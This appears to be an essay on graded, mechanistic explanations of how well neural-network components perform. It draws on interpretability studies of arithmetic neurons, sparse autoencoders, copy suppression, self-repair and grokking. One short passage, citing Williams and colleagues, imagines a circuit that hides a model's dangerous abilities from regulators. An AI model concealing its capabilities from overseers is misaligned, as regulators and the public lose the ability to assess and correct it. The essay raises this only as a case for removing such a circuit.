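Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how the language model Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, whereas a calculator follows the same procedure for every subtraction. One neuron is highly active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

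Narrow rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds 1 unit to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second does the same for every number from 140 to 160, and a third for every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets all 3 units, so the model outputs 158. If the first neuron were half as active, 158 would get 2.5 units and its nearest rival, 148, would get 2. The model would still give the right answer, but its margin would fall from 1 unit to 0.5.

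Nikankin and colleagues used patching to identify a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, then ranked the neurons inside it. In each of the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) were enough to complete the prompts correctly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a heuristic. It compared the prompts that activated a neuron most with the prompts to which the heuristic applies, and accepted a match if the overlap exceeded 0.6. Two neurons can therefore be matched to the same heuristic even though one covers nearly all the prompts to which it applies and the other covers far fewer.

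Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On prompts to which the heuristic applied, accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29%. They give two reasons why it didn't fall further. Some neurons don't respond to prompts that they should respond to, so the model was already answering those prompts without them. Other heuristics also support the right answer, so the model can still produce it when one heuristic is removed. The 29% figure therefore reflects both the neurons' effectiveness (the first reason) and their contribution (the second), without separating them.

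The model also gets some sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 wrong answers with 50 right ones and found that the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but that these neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. This suggests a graded explanation, in which the errors are due at least in part to how strongly the neurons performed their function, rather than to how many neurons had that function. However, both the difference and the sample were small.

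In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent numbers on a helix and use trigonometry to add them. Nikankin and colleagues had already said that an earlier finding about wave-like number features described only part of the mechanism. The two kinds of account may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to every number ending in 8 repeats its response every ten numbers, as a wave would.

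### Paths that supply part of an answer

A component can also respond to every input but supply only part of the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the size of the sum. Another computes the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15, and the two results together give 95.

Suppose the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97. Exactly one of them ends in 5, so the two paths together always give the right answer. Without the last-digit path, a guess among the ten numbers would be right 10% of the time. Without the estimate, only the last digit would be available. Two numbers below 100 have 20 possible sums that end in 5, so a guess would be right about 5% of the time.

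Measured by the accuracy lost when each is removed, the last-digit path therefore contributes 90% of the model's accuracy and the estimate contributes 95%. These contributions add up to far more than 100%, as they do for two pumps in a single line. Yet each path is 100% effective at its own part. A small loss of precision in one path can also greatly reduce accuracy. If the estimate covered 20 numbers instead of ten, two of them would end in 5, and the model would be right only half the time.

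### Detectors that miss cases

Many of the components researchers now study come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Each pattern has a detector, called a latent, that activates when the pattern is present. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one concept, such as "this word starts with S".

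Recall and precision describe how well a latent detects its concept. Recall is the percentage of relevant words on which the latent fires, and precision is the percentage of its firings that are on relevant words. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words that start with S, and the latent fires on 950 of them and on 50 other words. Its recall and precision are both 95%. Recall measures effectiveness, but precision matters too, because a latent that fired on every word would have perfect recall and be useless as a detector.

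*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) explains why a latent may miss cases that look easy. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Since "snake" always starts with S, the autoencoder can activate fewer latents by having the "snake" latent also represent the first letter. The "starts with S" latent then does not activate on "snake". This is called feature absorption, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, notes that the resulting gaps can look arbitrary to anyone who expects a general detector.

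Absorption also comes in degrees, which Chanin and colleagues describe by a number δ, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In a simplified version of their argument, the "starts with S" latent has an activity of 1 − δ on "snake", and the "snake" latent has an activity of 1 and supplies the missing fraction δ of the first-letter pattern. If δ is 0.4, the activities are 0.6 and 1, which total 1.6, compared with 2 when there is no absorption. The autoencoder still reproduces the original activations perfectly, so training, which penalises activity, pushes δ upwards.

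Absorption lowers the recall of the "starts with S" latent but improves the autoencoder's performance on its training objective. Someone who says the latent malfunctions is using the researcher's purpose as the standard, much as the ICE theory uses a designer's plan.

It's also unclear whether any part of the language model has fallen short. Researchers detect absorption by looking for words on which the main latent fails but a probe can still read the first letter from the activations. The activations therefore contain the information, but the autoencoder divides it up inconveniently. Since the autoencoder is a tool for describing the model, the missing 5% may come from an imperfect fit between the description and the model.

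SAEBench later added methods for detecting partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the missing pattern. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the newer metric makes comparisons between layers more reliable because it directly measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's result, whereas Chanin and colleagues relied on ablation.

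### One main job

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to describe everything that attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small does. The head is one of the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, where it lowers the logit of the correct name. They studied it on ordinary web text to find out why a model would contain such a head.

Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come next, because it has just appeared. A later attention head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

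To find out how much of the head's work this covers, they removed everything else. They kept the head's output only for the earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly (the top 5%), and from that output they kept only the part that lowered the word's own logit. They then measured *D*, the average distance between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after a change, using a standard measure called KL divergence. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

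1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) ÷ *D*(whole head ablated)

If ablating the head shifted the predictions by 0.1 and keeping only copy suppression shifted them by 0.0231, copy suppression would account for 76.9% of the head's effect, which is the reported figure. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the share was 88.1%.

Restricting only which words the head could read from preserved 95.2% of its effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained effect therefore seems to lie in what the head writes.

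The 76.9% measures how well a description fits the head. The other 23.1% of the head's effect might serve a second function, or the head might have one function that the description captures imperfectly. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a word. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring effectiveness. When the head attended strongly to a word in real text, that word was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases.

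The head can suppress a word successfully without improving the model's predictions. On ordinary text, its suppression improves predictions overall, and removing its direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. In the indirect-object task, the same activity makes the right answer less likely, so a researcher who graded the head only on that task would give it a negative score for performing its usual function.

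### Self-repair

Copy suppression can also distort ablation experiments. If a researcher ablates the heads that copy a name, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so some of the lost output comes back. Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair after ablating whole attention layers (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They were surprised to find it even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

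Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.5 units, and a researcher replaces its output with one from unrelated text, which adds about 0. If later components respond by adding 0.8 units more than before, the logit falls by only 0.7:

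self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.7 − (−1.5) = 0.8

As with Cummins's left kidney, the head was carrying more than the system loses without it.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. In Pythia-1B, they averaged the results over a million tokens of its training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, the right answer's logit even rose after the ablation. Researchers therefore cannot correct ablation scores by assuming that later components always restore a fixed fraction of the lost effect, such as half.

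Part of the repair comes from rescaling and doesn't require another component to take over the head's job. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. Ablating a head often makes that size smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and the head supplies 1.5 of it. If rescaling enlarges the remaining 8.5 by 2%, the logit falls by 1.33 rather than 1.5, to 8.67. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

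Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1.5 to the logit and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.8, together they add 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.7 and the calculation again gives a self-repair of 0.8. Here the ablation result is a fair measure of the head's net effect in the intact model, because the neuron normally cancels the rest.

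Backup heads come closest to repair in the ordinary sense. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup name movers attend less to a name when the main name movers are copying it. When the main ones stop, the backups attend to the name and copy it. Rushing and Nanda fed the backups the activations that the main name movers normally read, and the backups started copying names. So the backups are able to copy names all along, though they do little of the copying in this task. In the same task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to the two main suppressing heads.

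Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find backups, because a backup contributes little while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested methods that also remove the three main name movers. It scored each method by the chance that the method ranks one of the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Single ablation scored 0.603, and the paper's own method, which compares the intact model with the model without those name movers, scored 0.941.

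### Varying the dose

All these experiments compare a component at full strength with the same component removed or replaced. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish a backup that switches on when needed from a component that responds in proportion to an earlier signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore changed the signal gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set the core's activity by a number λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component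 *r* helped or hindered the right verdict. Within this range, the results fitted a straight line:

*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal either way, and γ is the slope. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1.5. In the intact model the component contributes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it slightly opposes the right verdict. At λ = 0.5 it contributes 0.25, and at λ = 0 it contributes 1. The middle value shows that the component responds steadily to the core, whereas someone who saw only the first and last values might conclude that a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

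Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. The evidence that repair follows a straight line is good in the true-or-false task, but Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text, where repair was much less regular. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases Ahmad and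 colleagues checked, far less than the roughly 30% reported by Rushing and Nanda, which suggests that the mix of causes depends on the task.

The method may matter more to a graded account than the dispute does. The slope γ is part of the function *f* that Craver's conditionals leave unspecified, and it gives the size and direction of a component's response. It also helps explain why different kinds of ablation give different scores. Replacing the core's activity with zero, an average or a value from another sentence sets λ to different values, and researchers usually don't check which value they have set.

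### Efficient circuits and grokking

Two circuits can both give the right answers but need very different resources. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to explain grokking. In grokking, a network first learns to answer every training example correctly while failing on new ones, and then, after much more training, becomes good at the new ones too.

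Most of their experiments used small transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. A network can learn a circuit that memorises the answers to its training examples, or one that works for any pair of numbers. Both circuits get all the training examples right, so they are equally effective there, but only the second is effective on new pairs.

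Training usually discourages large weights, a practice known as weight decay. The network minimises

loss = prediction error + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger logits for the right answers reduce the prediction error, but they require larger weights. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm. A more efficient circuit gets the same benefit for a smaller penalty, so training strengthens it at the expense of the other.

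A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so it needs more norm as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already handles the new examples. The following made-up figures illustrate the effect when both circuits produce a logit of 10.

| Training examples | Norm needed to memorise | Norm needed to generalise | Efficiency of memorising | Efficiency of generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
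| 500 | 20 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The critical size in this example is 1,500, where the circuits are equally efficient. Above it, training should eventually favour the generalising circuit. For the improvement to come late, the memorising circuit must also be quicker to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, performance on new examples never improved. When both circuits were equally quick to learn, performance improved without delay.

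They then tested four predictions on real networks:

- Only memorising should become less efficient as the training set grows. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. These networks needed more norm for the same logits when there were more examples, while generalising networks did not.
- A network that has learned to generalise should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough subset of the examples. This happened, and accuracy on new examples fell sharply once the subset was below a certain size. They call this ungrokking.
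- The strength of the weight decay should not affect the final accuracy after ungrokking, because it penalises both circuits alike. The results for different strengths were almost identical.
- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy. Out of 200 training runs, at least six ended this way, and one example reached 83% accuracy on new examples.

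The last result supports the theory less strongly than the others do, because the theory allowed for a mixture but did not require one. Efficiency also varied considerably between training runs, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than generalising ones. The main difficulty for the theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that some other tendency in training also favours efficient circuits, but they did not test this.

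Even so, ungrokking involves an experimental intervention on efficiency, which explanations of efficient coding in brains usually lack. Varma and colleagues changed the training set so that the other circuit became more efficient, and training replaced the first circuit with the second. This is good evidence that efficiency helps explain which circuit a small network ends up with.

The result concerns only parameter norm. A circuit with a small norm need not be faster, since a network of this kind does the same number of calculations whatever its weights are. Varma and colleagues also warn that efficiency is harder to define in large language models, where circuits contribute to different aspects of the output and none of them predicts the training text perfectly.

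### Role tags

When researchers label a component, they have to decide how much of this information to keep. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether AI agents could work out the roles of components in 84 small transformers. The correct roles were known because the transformers had learned to imitate programs written by people. Each of the 163 components had exactly one of five tags:

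- an indicator detects whether an input has some property;
- an aggregator combines information from several positions into a summary, such as a count;
- a router copies information from one position to another;
- a mapper transforms the input at each position separately, for example by looking up a value;
- a combiner merges two or more signals.

Agents got credit only for tags that matched exactly. The most accurate agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79% of the tags right.

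One of the transformers calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x's. Its first component detects whether each letter is an x. To test this, an agent replaced the component's output for an x with its output for another letter. The effect was about 0.97, where 1 is a complete switch, and about 0.99 in the opposite direction. The agent then tagged the component "indicator", which is correct but omits both numbers. A component with an effect of 0.6 might well have received the same tag.

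The agents also wrote a short description of each component, which judges marked as wrong, partially correct or correct. These grades measure how accurate the description is, not how well the component works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly treat an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts match the model's own. A description can therefore be perfectly faithful to a component that works badly, just as an accurate description of a useless pump predicts that it moves no water.

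Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The agent using Claude described eight of them correctly and two partially, while the agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong. The circuit includes redundant components and others that seem to promote the right answer but have little effect when ablated. The Gemini agent often mistook these apparent effects for real ones. Tags would not have shown which components were redundant and which were essential, since a router of either kind gets the same tag.

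Khan and colleagues designed their tags for this benchmark and do not claim that the tags cover every component. L10H7, for instance, would be awkward to classify. It moves information from an earlier word to the current position, as a router does, but uses it to make the model less likely to predict that word.

A tag sometimes applies only in part. An attention head that gives all its attention to one earlier token is a router, and one that averages ten tokens equally is an aggregator. A head that gives 60% of its attention to one token and spreads the rest over nine others does some of each. By contrast, a component that fires on only 60% of the x's is entirely an indicator, though not a very good one. A researcher could record the indicator's tag and recall separately, but for the head with divided attention she would have to say how much of each role it performs.

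## Whether graded accounts apply to neural networks

Philosophers developed most accounts of graded performance and malfunction for organs and artefacts. Philosophers who write about interpretability have mostly asked whether neural networks have mechanisms and how researchers should look for them. Neither group appears to have asked whether accounts of graded performance fit the components of a network. The argument below combines ideas from both groups, and none of the philosophers it draws on has endorsed it.

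Suppose an animal shelter uses a neural network to look for stray dogs in photos from street cameras. One of the network's neurons is active mainly when a photo shows a dog. It responds to 950 of 1,000 dogs in daytime photos, but to only 600 of 1,000 dogs in night photos. The argument for giving a graded mechanistic explanation of this difference runs as follows:

1. Interpretability researchers look for mechanistic explanations, which assign functions to a network's components.
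2. Many of these components perform their functions only partly.
3. To explain how well something performs, one needs an identified component, a function, a standard and a contrast case.
4. Researchers can specify all four for a neural network.
5. Graded mechanistic explanations therefore apply to neural networks.

In the example, the component is the neuron, its function is to detect dogs, the standard might be to respond to every dog, and the contrast case is the neuron's performance by day.

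There is good evidence that components often perform their functions only partly. For example, the arithmetic neurons respond to only some of the sums they should. The four requirements are slightly too strict, however, because one can explain why a neuron responds to 60% of dogs at night and 95% by day without deciding whether either rate is good.

### Networks as mechanisms

Many tools for explaining AI are narrow and show, for example, which part of a photo most influenced one output. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers also need to know how the whole system works, and that they should investigate it much as biologists study organisms. Programmers choose a network's architecture, but training determines what its parts do, so researchers have to discover which parts serve a specific function and how their activities fit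 together. These parts can be single neurons, circuits, or patterns spread over many neurons.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also describe interpretability as a search for mechanisms. They want researchers to pay more attention to behaviour, including how networks respond to unusual inputs and how their performance breaks down, because it is evidence about the mechanism. For example, if the network misses dogs in dim photos but not in blurred ones, the cause probably involves brightness.

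*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026) comes closest to a graded account. It treats a network as a mechanism with a purpose, and argues that judging whether the network fulfils that purpose requires taking it apart to see what its components contribute. One can equally ask how far the network fulfils its purpose and which components limit it, although "fulfils" suggests a yes-or-no answer.

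A strict mechanist could object that a network is only a set of mathematical operations. A complete mechanistic explanation should include all the relevant parts, but a description of a network usually leaves out the computer that runs it. Rabiza replies that such a description is a "mechanism sketch", which omits some physical detail on purpose but still explains which components do what. This reply works for effectiveness, because the neuron would respond to the same 600 dogs on any computer that did the calculation correctly. But energy use and speed depend on the hardware, so an explanation of either would have to include it. Rabiza makes an exception for cases where the hardware affects performance, such as a large language model running on a smartphone.

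### Which parts to grade

Explaining how well a part works requires first identifying the part, and there may be several ways to divide the same network. Rabiza describes an Anthropic study that used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The researchers could choose how many features to look for, and one feature may split into several narrower ones when that number is larger.

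Researchers often see this splitting as a problem because they assume a network has one correct division into parts. Williams and colleagues question this assumption, which they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which are the real parts, and the best choice among them depends on what the biologists want to explain or control.

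The choice affects how well a component seems to work. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 dogs in the daytime photos are greyhounds, and that the dog neuron responds to 55 of them and to 895 of the other 900 dogs. The neuron is then 95% effective at detecting dogs. If researchers then found a direction in the network's activations that responds to nearly all the greyhounds, they could describe the neuron as a detector of dogs other than greyhounds, and it would be over 99% effective. Both descriptions fit the same activations. A graded explanation therefore needs to keep the same component and the same function on both sides of a comparison. If someone counted all dogs at night but left out the greyhounds by day, part of the difference in effectiveness would come from the change of description.

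Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less willing to accept several divisions. They think a trained network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, made up of the calculations the network performs on the patterns it has learned. They argue that an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer could be far from this ideal only by a remarkable coincidence. That is a good reason to trust such an explanation, but it doesn't show that only one explanation could pass the test. An explanation in terms of dogs and another in terms of breeds might both predict the activations well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose.

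Some divisions are still much better supported than others. Kästner and Crook discuss a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers who found it tested its neurons on artificial curves in different colours, to check that they didn't just respond to certain curved objects. They then used their explanation to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Few components have passed a test this demanding. Kästner and Crook think that systems can be divided into parts with different functions to varying degrees, so graded explanations may work better for some networks than for others.

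### Having a function and performing it

*Context and Neural Function* (Barack, 2024) distinguishes the competence to perform a function from its performance. Some neurons in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex, can signal both how an object is moving and how far away it is. When nothing moves, they cannot signal movement, but they are still competent to do so. Likewise, the dog neuron isn't failing when it stays inactive on a photo of a car.

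According to Barack, a part can fail occasionally and still have a competence, but not if it always fails. For example, neurons in MT never signal touch, so they have no competence for signaling it. Barack doesn't say how many failures are too many, because he treats competence as something a part either has or lacks. With a graded account, we can instead measure how competent a part is.

The shelter's network does the same calculation every time it receives the same photo, whereas a brain cell may respond differently to the same sight from one moment to the next. The figure of 60% therefore means that the neuron always responds to the same 600 dogs and never to the other 400, not that it has a 60% chance of responding to each dog. Researchers can then look for what the 400 have in common.

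Barack also distinguishes the context that a part is in from the context in which we ask about its function. A car's piston can compress a mixture of fuel and air to speed the car up, or plain air to slow it down. While the car is speeding up, it is still true that the piston would compress plain air if the car were braking. Similarly, while the network is processing a daytime photo, it is still true that the dog neuron would respond to certain dogs in a nighttime photo. But if further training alters the neuron's weights, or someone removes the parts that feed into it, the neuron may lose its competence to detect dogs in any photo.

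The same distinction helps with neurons that respond to unrelated things. Barack describes sites in the rat's nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, that produce desire in a quiet environment and dread in a noisy one. Suppose the dog neuron also responds to bread in photos of kitchens, and half the photos it responds to show bread. As a dog detector, it has a precision of only 50%. But if later parts of the network use its activity to recognise bread in kitchens, it has a second function, and researchers should grade how well it performs each one separately. If the network instead answers "dog" to a photo of bread, the neuron's responses to bread are false alarms.

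To decide between these possibilities, researchers need evidence of what the neuron's activity represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activity must carry information about the thing it represents, the network must use this information, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the thing. Researchers could check the last condition by patching the neuron's activity from a photo of a dog into a run on a photo of a car and seeing whether the network becomes more likely to answer "dog". This condition suits a graded account because a detector can work badly only if it can be wrong.

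### Four standards

One could judge the dog neuron by its effect on the training loss, by what the network's designers intended, by what its users need, or by the neuron's own best performance. The same activity can count as good by one of these standards and bad by another.

Suppose the dog neuron responds to fewer dogs at night because a second neuron, active in dim photos, inhibits it. It then responds to 60% of dogs at night and to no foxes. Without the inhibition, it would respond to every dog but also to 5% of foxes. The table shows how many mistakes the network would make in 1,000 night photos if it answered "dog" whenever the dog neuron responded.

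| Night photos | Mistakes with inhibition | Mistakes without inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: 20 dogs and 980 foxes | 8 | 49 |
| Shelter's cameras: 500 dogs and 500 foxes | 200 | 25 |

Barack names learning as one source of norms for parts of the brain, alongside evolution, development and the brain's own control processes. The closest equivalent in a network is training, which reduces the loss. If every mistake counts equally, the inhibition reduces the loss, so the neuron works better with inhibition by this standard. The shelter's problem is then like that of the night worker with a healthy body clock, because nothing is wrong inside the network but its training doesn't suit the conditions in which the shelter uses it.

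Training is in one way a better standard than natural selection, because a developer can save the training data and copies of the network from each stage. But as with Winning's mice, these records don't settle whether the neuron's function is to detect dogs or to detect dogs in daylight.

The designers may have wanted a network that recognises animals at any time of day. By that standard, the neuron falls short at night. But their purpose was for the whole network, and they probably never knew this neuron existed. Grading the neuron by their purpose requires working out how much it must do for the network to succeed, which depends on what the other neurons do.

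The shelter's needs are the best standard for deciding whether to use the network or change it. But a network can do a job well even if nobody should want that job done. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another keeps the home addresses of public figures private, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. All three might be 100% effective, but a developer should remove the one that deceives regulators and probably keep the others.

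Comparing the neuron with its own best performance avoids questions about purpose. The neuron responds to 60% of dogs at night and 95% by day, so its performance at night is about 63% of its best. This measure is useful for attenuation, but it can overstate how well a neuron performs. A neuron that never responded to more than 10% of dogs would score 100% whenever it reached that level.

### Four contrast cases

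Comparing the neuron's responses to different inputs gives the most control. A researcher can take a daytime photo and darken it on a computer, so that the two inputs differ only in brightness and all the weights stay the same. If the neuron responds to the original but not to the dark version, she can patch activations from the bright run into the dark one, a few at a time, until the neuron responds. (A darkened photo may still differ from a real night photo, which can also contain glare.)

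A researcher can run the same network again with one number changed, whereas a cardiologist has to compare a patient's heart with a substitute. Kästner and Crook think researchers have a better chance of understanding networks than brains, partly because they can intervene on a network in any way and observe all the effects.

Comparing the network with an ablated version shows different things depending on what one ablates. Ablating the dog neuron shows how much the network depends on it, but not why the neuron misses dogs at night. To explain that, one has to ablate something that feeds into the neuron, such as the neuron that responds to dim light.

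Researchers can also compare a network with its own checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Suppose that halfway through training, the dog neuron responded to 90% of dogs at night but also to many foxes. This would suggest that the inhibition developed later and reduced the confusion with foxes. Such a comparison helps explain how the neuron came to work as it does. It is less useful for finding what limits the neuron now, because many weights may have changed since the checkpoint, and the neuron may not even have been a dog detector then.

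Another model might have a neuron that responds to 90% of dogs at night. The two models may differ in size, architecture and training data, any of which could explain why one neuron does better. Kästner and Crook expect that findings about one model will often apply to others, since systems that perform a complex task efficiently may come to work in similar ways. But the researcher still has to show that the two neurons have the same function. If the other model instead detects dogs with a pattern spread over 50 neurons, it may have no single neuron to compare.

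### Efficiency and the definition of mechanistic interpretability

On some definitions, certain graded explanations are not part of mechanistic interpretability at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term for explanations with four properties:

- they are model-level, which means that they concern the network itself and not a larger system that uses it;
- they are ontic, which means that they refer to real things and not to useful fictions;
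- they are causal-mechanistic, which means that they trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps;
- they are falsifiable, which means that evidence could show them to be wrong.

As an example of a non-ontic explanation, they imagine someone saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk. This describes a chain of causes, but the aether doesn't exist. They also say that the circuit efficiency account of grokking can be seen as non-ontic, "through the hypothesised efficiency metric". They don't develop this remark, but presumably they mean that a network contains weights and activations but no additional thing called efficiency.

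Efficiency here compares a logit with a parameter norm. Both are real quantities, so their ratio is no more a fiction than a car's fuel consumption is. The objection that efficiency is a fiction is stronger when a network contains both a memorising and a generalising circuit, because researchers then have to decide which weights belong to which. Varma and colleagues measured memorising in separate networks, so their claims about memorising circuits inside ordinary networks were partly inferences.

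A better reason for excluding the account is that it explains why training strengthened one circuit at the expense of another, not how the finished network computes an answer. The explanation is still causal, because weight decay acts on the weights at every step of training.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude explanations that appeal to a thing's purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". Graded explanations rely on functions, but this need not exclude them, because researchers can use a function to decide what to measure without treating it as a cause of the result. Suppose they say that the dog neuron fails to respond to dogs at night because another neuron inhibits it. This explanation concerns the network itself, refers to real neurons and describes a cause, and it would be wrong if removing the inhibition made no difference. It can therefore have all four properties if the researchers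 also trace the steps in between.

Whether a graded account is called mechanistic matters little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that work outside their definition can be valuable, including as a source of ideas for mechanistic explanations. For example, knowing that one circuit is more efficient than another might lead a researcher to look for the weights responsible.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

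Some critics think looking for mechanisms in neural networks is mostly a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare networks to the weather, in which vast numbers of weak interactions produce large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't try to predict these patterns by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph. They also argue that a short summary would leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks arise.

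Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record supports their view. In March 2025, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts with patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour.

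Kästner and Crook had already replied to the worry about complexity by arguing that researchers don't have to examine every weight, because the same patterns can recur many times in a network. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet the researchers who found it could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Williams and colleagues add that a mechanism can have components at any scale, so mechanistic explanations need not favour the smallest parts. Kästner and Crook even count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, so the dispute is partly about what the term covers.

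These replies don't address the complaint about the field's record. One well-understood circuit in an image network is weak evidence that researchers could explain a large language model in the same way, or that the results would be worth the effort.

The argument about unusual cases is the most relevant to graded explanation. "This neuron detects dogs" is short but leaves out the 400 dogs the neuron missed. A graded description is longer because it gives the rates for day and night and the reason they differ, but the shelter can use it to predict when mistakes are likely. Such a description can stay short only if the mistakes follow a pattern. If each of the 400 misses had a different cause, the explanation would be little more than a list of causes.

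Talk of partial performance could also protect a bad hypothesis. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different collection of text, it responded most strongly to other kinds. It is more likely that the neuron never had the proposed function, but a researcher could keep the hypothesis by saying that the neuron performed its function badly on the new text. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing separately how the neuron affects the model's answers, and by saying in advance what result would make them give up the hypothesis.

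Another of their examples is harder to classify. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components that the language model Chinchilla used for a certain task, but these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the explanation was only partial and that other parts of the model must be involved. This follows if the whole model did as well as before, because other parts must then have compensated. But if the whole model got worse by a similar amount, the same components might have been doing the same job less effectively. To tell these cases apart, one has to compare the drop in the components' performance with the drop in the model's.

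### Sorting the causes of a missed dog

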